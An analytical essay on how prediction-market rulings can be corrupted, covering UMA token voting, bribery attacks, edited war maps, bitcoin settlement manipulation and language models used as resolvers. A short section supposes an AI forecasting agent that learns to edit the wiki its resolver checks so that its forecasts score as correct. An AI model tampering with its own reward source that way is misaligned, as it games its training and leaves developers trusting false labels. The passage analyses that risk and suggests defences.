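The threat of a final ruling deters dishonesty in the cheaper stages of an oracle only if nobody can corrupt that ruling. One way to corrupt it is to control the vote by buying voting tokens, bribing their owners or voting on one's own bets. The other is to change what the judges read, such as a map, a news report or a price. Defences against one kind of attack often don't prevent the other.

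### Voting for the answer others will give

UMA's token holders, like Kleros's jurors, do best by voting with the majority, so the facts matter to them mainly as a clue to how others will vote. An announcement by a large holder or by Polymarket can be just as good a clue.

Both kinds of announcement came in March 2026, in a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, and he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes what followed. On March 29, with no fresh news of a conversation, the price of Yes climbed to 96.5% after a holder with about 10% of UMA's vote announced a Yes on the chat service Discord. Polymarket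 then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to No.

Some voters may have accepted Polymarket's reading of the rules. But the price followed both announcements, even though neither added any evidence about a phone call. Although the final No is good evidence of how the voters coordinated, it is therefore only weak evidence of whether the two presidents talked.

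### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker can exploit this dependence on other voters very cheaply. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, sets out the method, which he credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is No and each voter earns $10 for siding with the majority. The attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins. A voter's earnings are then:

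| | Vote No (true) | Vote Yes, without the bribe | Vote Yes, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most others vote Yes | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, Yes pays better in both rows. A voter who cares only about money will choose it even if convinced that the attack will fail. If everyone reasons this way, Yes wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attack is named after the size of the promised bribe, the ordinary reward P plus a small amount, epsilon.

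The voters have to believe the promise, but a blockchain program could make it credible by holding the money and releasing it automatically. UMA's scrambled ballots would not prevent this, since voters later reveal them and the program could read the result. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) study cheap contracts of this kind for bribing the validators who maintain a blockchain, and find that a briber can often verify cryptographically that a validator did as instructed. In the same setting, *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes that reward obedience from bribes that pay only if the attack succeeds. Buterin's version is cheaper than either because it pays only if the attack fails.

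How much an attacker must promise a voter depends on what the voter loses by being in the minority. At UMA's original penalty of about 0.1% a vote, someone with 10,000 staked tokens, worth $5,100 in May 2026, would lose about $5. A promise of $6 would more than cover that. Buterin describes a stronger penalty, proposed by Paul Sztorc, that grows as the vote gets closer and takes a minority voter's whole deposit when the split is nearly even. The attacker would then have to promise this voter more than $5,100. However, the same rule would also take the deposits of honest voters who narrowly lost a vote on an ambiguous question.

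Buterin also considers letting the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the last one. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round as well, but if voters expect even one distant round to be corrupt, they have an incentive to cooperate with the attacker in every round before it, including the current one.

The argument is weaker for large holders than for small ones. A false ruling could lower the value of UMA's token, and a holder with a quarter of the votes can do a lot to prevent such a ruling. The owner of 10,000 tokens suffers the same percentage fall whichever way they vote, so the $6 is still worth taking. Some voters will also refuse a bribe on principle. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin mining had survived despite a similar weakness. None of the disputes described here involved a known bribe.

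In a second post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015), he explains why better counting can't solve the problem. If 80% of voters say B, they may be honest and the other 20% corrupt. Or the answer may be A, and the 80% may have taken a bribe to hide it. The program receives the same votes in both cases. He proposes letting a dissenter force a fork, as on Augur, and leaving the token's users to decide which version to value.

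The incentives can be strong. In his example, a voter who joins a false majority earns P, while one who votes truthfully and stakes 50P to raise the alarm gains 55P if users abandon the false version. Raising a false alarm against a truthful majority costs 60P. The design moves the final decision from voters to users, who must know the truth and care enough to act on it. UMA has no such fork, so its token holders make the final decision unless Polymarket intervenes.

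### The Ukraine minerals market

A voter who owns enough tokens can decide the result without bribing anyone. In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. It resolved to Yes on March 25, although nobody had confirmed a deal. The two governments didn't sign one until April 30, so the correct answer for March was No.

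CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one person used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. That is not a majority, so other voters must also have chosen Yes. The vote alone doesn't show whether they misread the evidence, held Yes shares themselves or expected the large holder to win.

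Polymarket had told voters that a Yes was premature. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes its admission that the market had resolved against "the expectations of our users and our clarification". Polymarket called this unprecedented and promised better monitoring, and UMA also promised improvements, but Polymarket gave no refunds because it said this "wasn't a market failure". Devor reports that Polymarket did refund traders in another case where it disagreed with UMA's ruling. Polymarket's note decided the outcome of the Trump and Xi market, but voters ignored its note in the minerals market, so traders could not rely on Polymarket's opinion either.

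### What a majority of UMA would cost

The usual test of a token vote is whether control costs more to buy than it can win. Let K be the value of the tokens an attacker needs, ℓ the fraction of that value the attacker loses afterwards, and G the gain from a false ruling. Ignoring fees, the attack is profitable if

G > ℓK.

Augur's fork pushes ℓ towards 1, because tokens in a false version should become worthless. On UMA, ℓ depends on how far the price falls when people learn of the attack.

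Devor gives UMA's price in May 2026 as 51 cents and the value of all tokens as about $46 million, which implies some 90 million tokens. Far fewer vote. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes on the minerals market, about 20 million took part. The table assumes the same turnout, a simple majority and a constant token price:

| Route to a majority | Tokens to buy | Cost | Attacker's loss if UMA then halves in value |
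|---|---|---|---|
| Buy half of all tokens | 45 million | $23.0 million | $11.5 million |
| Outvote everyone else with new tokens | 20 million | $10.2 million | $5.1 million |
| Start with 5 million of the 20 million votes | 10 million | $5.1 million | $3.8 million |

The $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran, described earlier, is a suitable comparison. If a tenth of its trading volume was again at stake, that would be $34.5 million. An attacker who bought 11.3 million shares in the false answer at 10 cents would gain 90 cents on each, or $10.2 million. That would cover the second route even if UMA became worthless. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported on separate bets on a ceasefire between the two countries, which drew more than $170 million in trading. On the same assumption, about $17 million was at stake,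 which is less than the cost of half of all UMA but more than the cost of the other two routes.

These estimates make an attack look easier than it would be. Buying millions of tokens would raise their price, and few traders might be willing to sell so many shares at 10 cents. A suspicious purchase could also prompt Polymarket to settle the market itself. But an attacker who controlled UMA would have that control over every open dispute at once. Briefs (2026), summarising an analysis by Bloomberg, reports 230 contested contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading. UMA's token was therefore probably worth too little to protect the largest markets.

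The weakness was already visible in 2025. CryptoSlate quotes a calculation by 0xngmi, the pseudonymous founder of the data site DefiLlama, that 51% of UMA's tokens were worth $63 million while Polymarket held $120 million of its users' money.

The test also misses people who bought their tokens long ago. At the valuation 0xngmi used, the 5 million tokens in the minerals vote were worth roughly $7 million, about the market's total trading volume. Buying them just for that market would have made little sense, but someone who already owned them could vote with them at almost no extra cost.

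### Voters with money on the answer

Nothing stops UMA token holders from voting on Polymarket disputes in which they have money at stake, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. It describes a user who had bet $567 and had to wait for UMA's voters to rule on a disputed question about a truce between Israel and Hezbollah. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, cites the Journal's finding that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. The Journal also connected at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts, and found that at least one voter had a stake in the answer in about one dispute in five.

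BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* describes the Bloomberg analysis, which also found that voting power was concentrated. Of more than 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years, nine accounted for half of the voting power. One person can own several wallets, as allegedly happened in the minerals vote, so fewer than nine people could control those nine addresses.

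Devor's check for Barron's found conflicts of interest far more often. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that went to a UMA vote, 36 (72%) had voters with active bets, and all of those voters sided with their own bets. The gap between 72% and one in five is too large to be chance, so the two newspapers probably counted different disputes or matched wallets differently.

The perfect agreement between bets and votes does not by itself show corruption, because someone who has studied a question and concluded that the answer is No may honestly bet on No and vote for it. To show corruption, an investigator would have to find that voters who had bet on the outcome were wrong more often than voters who had not, or that they changed their votes after changing their bets. Neither newspaper reported such a comparison.

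UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcomes and were "meaningless to the final resolution". This answers the charge that the votes decided the sampled cases, but it does not rule out indirect influence, because a holder who announces a vote early can change what others expect, as in the Trump and Xi market.

Polymarket replied that voters must stake tokens and that penalties for incorrect votes create "strong financial disincentives". The penalty looks weak at the original rate, because a voter with $5,100 in UMA and $1,000 riding on a false answer risks only about $5. The false vote therefore pays if it has more than about a 0.5% chance of changing the result. Such a small holder's vote would rarely have that much influence, but the vote of one of the ten largest wallets easily could. Polymarket also said that only 0.21% of its markets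 had gone to a UMA vote in the past year. This limits the direct damage, although unchallenged answers also depend on what people expect UMA to decide.

A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts he held. He defended the practice after UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about effort, because reading a long dispute takes time, and people with money on the answer have already spent that time. But courts and arbitration deal with this by paying people to study cases in which they have no stake.

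### When the company makes the ruling

The dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale raises the question of who is responsible for a ruling that Polymarket outsources. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. The two traders who sued in New York in July 2026 named Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, among the defendants. According to The Block, they argue that Polymarket's promise to settle by fixed rules was misleading because a requirement of public confirmation was added after the fact. They want the $1 a share that a Yes would have paid, along with other damages. The Defiant reports that they also seek triple damages and an injunction, and that Polymarket had not publicly responded when the suit became known.

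The traders' complaint is mainly about Polymarket's note to voters, not bought votes. If the traders win on that ground, Polymarket could be liable for influencing a vote it describes as independent. A win for Polymarket would leave traders with little recourse when voters follow such a note.

Kalshi makes the final ruling on its own markets, so an attacker can't control a ruling by buying tokens, and anyone with a complaint knows which company to hold responsible. A spokesperson told Barron's that Kalshi avoids disputes with contracts that provide for "all possible event scenarios". The dispute over Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl suggests that this claim is too optimistic.

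A company has its own interests, such as keeping large customers, satisfying its regulator and avoiding an embarrassing payout. An affiliate of Kalshi also trades on the exchange. The federal regulator can examine such conflicts, but a trader who thinks the staff misjudged the evidence has no independent panel to appeal to. Kalshi's arrangement is probably safer against an outside attacker but gives less protection against the operator.

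Some systems are designed to work without judges. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes outcome markets on the blockchain exchange Hyperliquid, where the computers that run the network automatically read a preselected data source. This leaves no token vote to buy, but anyone who can change the source can change the ruling, because no person checks whether its data make sense.

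### A false advance on a war map

On November 15, 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. The market used an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, as its source. Somebody at the institute edited the map to show Russian control of an important crossroads, although nothing indicated such an advance. The market resolved to Yes, and the edit was gone by the following morning.

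Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the bets at $1.3 million and says some buyers stood to profit by 33,000%, which means they had paid about 0.3 cents for a share worth a dollar. The institute said two days later that the edit was unauthorised. It then removed a researcher's name from the maps and from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that he had lost his job. The institute did not confirm this or explain the motive, so a link between the edit and a bet is strongly suspected but not established.

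Even the timing is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places the change shortly before 10:48 UTC on November 15, whereas the institute dated it to the night of November 15, Washington time, many hours later. A resolver who kept a dated copy of each map could tell which account was right.

The institute also told 404 Media that it objected to the use of its maps for betting and had not consented to it. DeepState, a Ukrainian project with its own map of the front, made a similar objection that month, about the use of its map rather than Polymarket's rulings. Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* reports that Polyglobe, a separate tool for traders, had added DeepState's map to a globe showing Polymarket's bets. DeepState suspected that Polyglobe's makers had copied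 the map or used a free connection intended for military and humanitarian users. The makers apologised and removed the map.

Publishers have practical reasons to object to having their data used to settle markets. They design their checks for their own readers, and a market can let someone make thousands of dollars from an error that would normally last a few hours and matter to nobody. The institute had to deal with the consequences of a market it neither ran nor profited from. A publisher that objects can also withdraw its data, leaving the resolver without the named source.

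Reporters and measuring instruments are similarly vulnerable to manipulation. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, reported that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed his account of an Iranian missile strike on which a Polymarket market depended. In April the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint over suspected tampering with a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, whose readings Polymarket used to settle bets on the city's temperature. The complaint showed that the suspicion was serious, but only an investigation could establish who had interfered with the sensor.

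### Five-minute bets on bitcoin

Some manipulators can briefly change the fact that a record measures, so they don't need to falsify the record. For example, Polymarket offers contracts on whether bitcoin's price will go up or down over five minutes. Someone who has bet on Up can buy bitcoin just before the end to push the price above its starting level.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a study from Stanford and Singapore Management University, tested whether this was happening. It compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contracts launched on February 12, 2026. The main measure was the gap between purchases and sales in each ten-second interval. After the launch, this gap was about 50% larger in the final ten seconds of each period, relative to the rest of the period. The increase was 3.9 times as large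 in the 6% of periods when the contract was still close to even odds as in the others.

The price also tended to reverse. Within ten seconds of settlement, about a quarter of the last-moment move disappeared in the close cases, and about a tenth in the rest. If traders had been reacting to real news, the move should have lasted.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of periods with the most unusual final burst of trading, without looking at the contract's price or outcome. When the burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. These bursts are hard to explain as dealers innocently buying bitcoin to offset contracts they had sold, because a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to offset and a careful dealer would have built up the position gradually.

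The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets together made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even the rest of the time, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious periods. Because the researchers chose the wallets for their profits, some owners may simply have been lucky.

The test of cost against gain applies here too. A manipulator who buys bitcoin to push up its price can sell it again, so the manipulation costs only the fees and any loss from the price falling back before the sale. That made it worthwhile to disturb the much larger bitcoin market to profit on Polymarket. In a typical five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance.

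Polymarket's price oracle, Chainlink, combined prices from many exchanges and twice took a median, the middle value. This failed because the exchanges were not independent. When the price moves on the largest exchange, other traders quickly exploit the difference, and prices on the others follow. A median protects against a few false readings, but here every exchange was correctly reporting a price that somebody had deliberately moved.

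Averaging over time worked much better. Polymarket began settling the contracts on a 30-second average price on August 7, 2026, and lengthened it to 60 seconds on August 14. If a trader raises the price by $60 for the last ten seconds, a 60-second average rises by only $10. In the 79 days before the change, underdogs facing a favourite with at least a 90% chance won 27% of the time when there was a large late push against the favourite, compared with 0.7% in normal periods. After the change, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%.

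The profits that 921 suspected manipulators made in the suspicious periods also fell, from $7.4 million before the change to $8,000 after it. Dai and colleagues had again chosen the wallets for their earlier profits, so some of that fall would have happened without the change. The success rates are more convincing because they do not depend on selecting wallets that had already made money. The researchers also found little evidence that manipulators had spread their purchases over the whole minute instead.

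Longer contracts were also less vulnerable. For the fifteen-minute version, which originally settled the same way, the final imbalance rose by about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. Over a longer period, bitcoin is more likely to have moved too far for one late push to change the outcome.

Labels from the older five-minute contracts would be accurate in a narrow sense, since they record whether the price was above or below the line at the close. But a model trained to predict them would partly learn the habits of manipulators. Labels based on a one-minute average would contain much less of that noise.

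### What the defences cost

Each defence delays the answer, gives somebody more discretion or does both:

| Defence | Cost in speed | Cost in discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | Wait until enough of them report | Somebody must decide whether they agree and are really independent |
| Median of many readings | Little, if readings are automatic | Little, once the rules fix the list of sources |
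| Longer averaging or waiting period | The length of the period | Little, if the rules fix it in advance |
| Exception for plainly false data | Time to investigate | Considerable, unless the rules define "plainly false" |
| Ban on interested judges | Time to check their holdings | Somebody must decide what counts as an interest |

The value of extra sources depends on whether their errors are independent. If three sources each have a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the risk is still 5%. Rival war maps can provide a real check. Responsible Statecraft reports that when the institute's map showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk that October, maps from DeepState and Liveuamap did not. But the front line is hard to locate, so maps made in good faith will also disagree, and a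 rule that requires agreement may leave some questions unanswered.

A waiting period would have worked better at Myrnohrad. If the rules had required a captured position to remain on the map for 24 hours, the false advance would not have counted. The earthquake markets described earlier used a similar delay. The rule would also have delayed payouts by a day and excluded any real advance that Ukraine reversed within hours. For most training labels, a day's delay matters little.

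Exceptions for false data mainly help against crude errors. Buterin's example of a corrupt report is a temperature of four billion degrees in San Francisco, which nobody would accept. A dishonest editor will make a smaller change, such as adding one degree or one more crossroads. A broad exception would let voters reject such a report, but it would also let them reject an accurate source that had cost them money. A narrower rule could exclude a report if its publisher withdraws it within a fixed time. This rule would have covered the Myrnohrad case without asking voters to judge the fighting.

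A ban on interested judges is hard to enforce because it requires identifying them. Blockchain records let the Journal connect many wallets to Polymarket accounts, but somebody who expects a ban can bet through a new wallet or a friend. A ban also removes some of the people who know the dispute best, and it can concentrate voting power. If a holder with 25% of the votes must stand aside, another who had 30% now controls 40% of the remaining votes. Bans are therefore more practical for a small, paid panel whose members disclose their holdings than for an anonymous token vote. They don't prevent bribery, since a judge with no stake in the outcome can still accept money.

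Reducing what a manipulator can gain may be easier than protecting every judge and source. An exchange could limit how many shares one person may hold, although a manipulator might spread them over many accounts. Dai and colleagues also suggest settling at a random moment, so that a manipulator doesn't know when to interfere. This adds little delay, but traders must trust whoever or whatever draws the random number.

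### When a model can influence its own label

A model in training can face a similar incentive, even though it has no money at stake. A 0-or-1 reward depends only on whether the model's output matches the stored label, so the model can get a 1 by improving its output or, if its actions can affect the source, by changing the label.

Suppose an AI agent forecasts whether a company will announce a product by Friday, and the resolver checks a public wiki that the agent can edit. If its ordinary forecasts earn an average reward of 0.6 and runs in which it edits the page earn 1, training will make such edits more common once the agent has tried them a few times, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. A forecaster that can trade has a similar opportunity if its reward depends on a later market price, and one that can write to journalists might learn which messages produce headlines that support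 its forecasts.

Unlike a trader pushing bitcoin, the agent may lose nothing by trying, because the reward includes no penalty for the attempt unless the developer adds one. Using several sources and a waiting period would make such attempts harder, though not impossible. For questions about the past, the developer can save a copy of the evidence before the model runs. That isn't possible for future events, so the developer should choose a source the model cannot change and keep a record of the model's actions until the label is final.

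## Language models as resolvers

Reading the evidence for every question in a training set is slow and somewhat expensive when people do it. Some developers now use a language model instead, which costs little and has no bets on the outcome. But models misread evidence in their own ways, and different models often make the same mistake.

### How resolving differs from forecasting

Before the Bureau of Labor Statistics published January's unemployment rate, a model could only estimate the probability that it was above 4.3%. Afterwards, the model had to find the Bureau's report and apply Kalshi's terms to it. Kota compares resolution to fact-checking, in which a reader decides whether documents support a claim.

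A forecaster can reason well and still be wrong about a single event, so evaluators judge its probabilities over many questions. A resolver's errors are harder to excuse because the answer usually exists somewhere. It fails when it misses the decisive page, confuses dates or misreads the rule.

One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the start of 2026. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No, on the grounds that a forecast does not show that the index passed that level. That reasoning was sound, but it supported the answer "not enough evidence", which the experiment did not allow.

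A forecaster with little evidence should fall back on what usually happens. If a resolver does the same, its label is itself a forecast, and a model trained on such labels is rewarded for making the same guess. The labels are then least reliable for surprising events, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to learn about.

### A forecaster trained on another model's rulings

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 events whose outcomes another model had declared. For each event, the forecaster read news from before a cutoff date and gave a probability. The resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles, which the forecaster never saw, and decided whether the event had happened. The resolver's parameters never changed, and it never saw the forecasts.

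The reward was the log score with its sign reversed, so that higher was better. The forecaster made four attempts at predicting each event. The training program subtracted the average reward of the four attempts from each attempt's reward and made the above-average attempts more likely.

Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on later events, using 500 questions from the same automated process and 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Lower is better in every column of the table. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

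| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

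These are large gains from a low starting point, since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Some of the improvement may come from learning that most questions end in No. If 30% of the Metaculus questions resolved to Yes, roughly the platform's usual share, always forecasting 30% would score 0.21. The trained model did better than that, so it probably learned more than the overall rate of Yes answers.

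The Metaculus result is also the better evidence about the quality of the labels, because Gemini did not resolve those questions. If Gemini's labels had mostly reflected its own biases, learning to predict them would not have helped much on another platform. But Turtel and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so the error rate is unknown.

### Whether a resolver's errors are only noise

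Turtel and colleagues argue that because the resolver never sees the forecasts, its errors "introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals". The second half of this claim is right, because the resolver had resolved every question before training began. The forecaster therefore could not influence its own labels, unlike an agent that can edit the page its resolver reads.

But errors can be independent of the forecaster and still follow a pattern. A resolver that answers No whenever a search finds nothing will be wrong mainly about obscure events that did happen. By the label-noise formula, a resolver that misses one real event in ten shrinks the best-scoring forecast on every question by a tenth. If the misses are all in one subject, such as minor regulatory decisions, a model can learn to lower its forecasts on that subject alone.

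Turtel and colleagues discarded events that the resolver could not settle with high confidence. This removes some errors, but not those the resolver makes confidently, and it can bias the sample in the other direction. Events that don't happen may leave no news reports, so a cautious resolver may discard too many of them, and the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

Even random errors have a large effect under this reward. Suppose the four attempts at an event that really happened are 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Subtracting the average reward from each gives:

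| Forecast | With the correct label, Yes | With the wrong label, No |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.059 | +1.15 |
| 95% | −0.005 | +0.46 |
| 98% | +0.027 | −0.46 |
| 99% | +0.037 | −1.15 |

One wrong label discourages a 99% forecast about thirty times as strongly as one correct label encourages it, so a few labeling errors on near-certain events are enough to make a model too cautious.

Studies of other tasks differ on how much label noise is tolerable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found little harm in most settings with up to 30% of labels wrong, though noise generally did more harm on tasks where the model's training reward levelled off quickly. Zhu and Kang found no safe level. Accuracy fell steadily as errors increased, with a measurable loss at 20–30%, and even 10% shortened the models' reasoning. With half the labels wrong, training methods designed to cope with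 noise still did 3.1–7.3% worse than ordinary training on clean data. Both studies used tasks with one correct answer, so neither measured how much confidence a forecaster would lose.

### A human check of 100 rulings

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, checked their resolver against a person. Their company, FutureSearch, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and to resolve them the following January. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, for which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five.

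An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The questions were also easier to resolve than a typical set. The agents had drafted 14,073 questions, and the system kept only those that another agent rated "very certainly" resolvable by machine and that passed tests of quality and ambiguity. A developer who imports questions from a prediction market should expect more errors.

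The expert annulled three questions, all of which lacked source data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and the sources named in the other two questions did not publish the data. The system caught one of the three. If 3% of the whole set needed annulling, the system should have annulled about 45 questions, but it annulled five.

Opus made all five of those annulments, and the Gemini agents would have made none. Opus received a question only when the Gemini agents disagreed, so if they agreed on an answer to an unanswerable question, that answer was final. Bosse and colleagues say Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for Yes or No and did not list annulment as an option. A fairer test would list "annul" and "too early" as ordinary answers and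 include enough questions where they are correct.

The agents also had trouble proving that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong, because a lack of search results did not mean that nobody had been added. Checking the office's database was the reliable method, but agents often struggle with search forms, pages that load data after a click, and long PDF files. For a prominent event such as an American attack on Greenland, a lack of reports would have been good evidence that it had not happened. Because about 70% of the questions resolved to No, a resolver that answers No whenever it finds no reports can look accurate overall while missing many events that did happen.

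The choice of model mattered for a question about whether a US transport department page would list certain grants during a set period. Gemini treated an update to the page within the period as proof. Depending on the prompt, Opus either reported that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the period in an internet archive.

Gemini 3 Pro was the study's best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5, but Gemini agents had also decided most of the answers used to score the forecasts. If a model misunderstands a question the same way in both roles, its forecast looks correct. The gap between the two scores is about 22 points of squared error over the whole set, so shared mistakes would explain it only if they saved Gemini a full point on 22 questions. That seems unlikely, given that only about 60 rulings were probably wrong. Shared mistakes could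 change the winner in a closer contest, so an evaluator should use a resolver from outside the group of models it is comparing.

### Agreement with UMA

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tested five models on harder questions, using 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The models could search for information from before UMA's decision. Each answered three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final resolution on 89.58% of the markets, Qwen Max on 89.19%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.03%, GPT-4o on 78.38%, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search on 71.43%.

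The study treats UMA's resolution as the ground truth, but the voters can be wrong, as they were about the Ukraine minerals deal, so a model's rate of agreement with them doesn't establish how accurate it is. Suppose the voters are right about 90% of disputed markets and a model agrees with them on 90%. The model could be right every time, if it disagrees only where the voters are wrong, or just 80% of the time, if it repeats all their mistakes and adds its own elsewhere.

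A model could also match the ruling by predicting how UMA's voters will decide. Before the vote, it could read traders' arguments, Polymarket's notes and perhaps the market's price. In the dispute over Zelenskyy's outfit, a model that answered No would have shown that it could anticipate how the voters define a suit, which is a different skill from reading evidence about an event.

Many of the markets may also have been easier to resolve than the word "disputed" suggests. The study gives "proposed", "disputed", "proposed", "resolved" as a typical history, in which nobody challenged the second proposal, so the answer did not depend on a vote. UMA (2025) attributes more than 80% of disputes to premature proposals. The answer to such a question is often clear by the second proposal.

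Asking the same model again does not help much. The search version of GPT-4o agreed least with UMA, yet it gave the same answer all three times on 86% of the markets. A better test would have people with no bets on the markets settle a sample of disputed ones without knowing UMA's ruling, then compare their answers with those of the models and UMA.

### Voting, debate and shared mistakes

If models made unrelated mistakes, a vote among several would correct most of them. Kota tested this on his 1,189 Kalshi questions with DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in his text but GPT-4o in his tables. All three read the same sources, up to ten per question, and had to answer Yes or No with a confidence between 0 and 1.

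The best single model, DeepSeek, agreed with Kalshi's ruling on 82.42% of the questions. A simple majority vote among the models reached 82.93%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.43%. When each model read the others' reasoning and could then change its answer, agreement was only 76.11%, lower than for any of the models alone.

Kota concludes that during debate, confident but mistaken models talked others out of correct answers. His own counts make this an unlikely explanation for most of the seven-percentage-point drop in accuracy. The models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two. The debate system's answers were already worse before any debate. When its models agreed in the first round, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% for unanimous answers in the voting system.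 The cause may be the prompts, which differed between the two systems. The experiment does show that debate cost more and made answers worse about as often as it made them better.

Voting helped so little because the models' errors overlapped. With three models that are each right 82% of the time and make unrelated errors, the majority is right with probability

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 91%.

Kota measured the overlap by scoring each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlating these scores between models. A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean identical ones. The correlation was 0.529 between the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.580 between the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.689 between DeepSeek and Llama.

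To see what 0.689 means, let a and b be the two models' error rates and r the correlation. The probability that both are wrong is

ab + r √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

DeepSeek was wrong on 17.6% of the questions and Llama on 18.8%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 3.3%. Their errors were correlated (r = 0.689), so both were wrong on 13.5%, and Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong. All three models gave the same wrong answer to 114 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been unrelated.

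Some of this overlap came from the shared evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host the television show *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the sources mentioned him, and all three models answered No. Another asked whether the first US budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion but did not say that a bill had become law, so all three models again answered No. Kota calls this a shared bias, although a careful person with the same sources might also have hesitated.

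Running separate searches would probably reduce the overlap more than adding a fourth model that reads the same pages. Varying the prompt can also help. In the FutureSearch study, two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed on 100 or more with the agent that had a different prompt.

### Systems that UMA and Chainlink have built

In June 2025, UMA announced the Optimistic Truth Bot, a model-based resolver that it has run on live Polymarket questions. Its router decides how to handle each question, its solver either searches the web or writes code to query a database, and its overseer checks the result and can send it back. At launch, the bot only published recommendations, and people still made the proposals.

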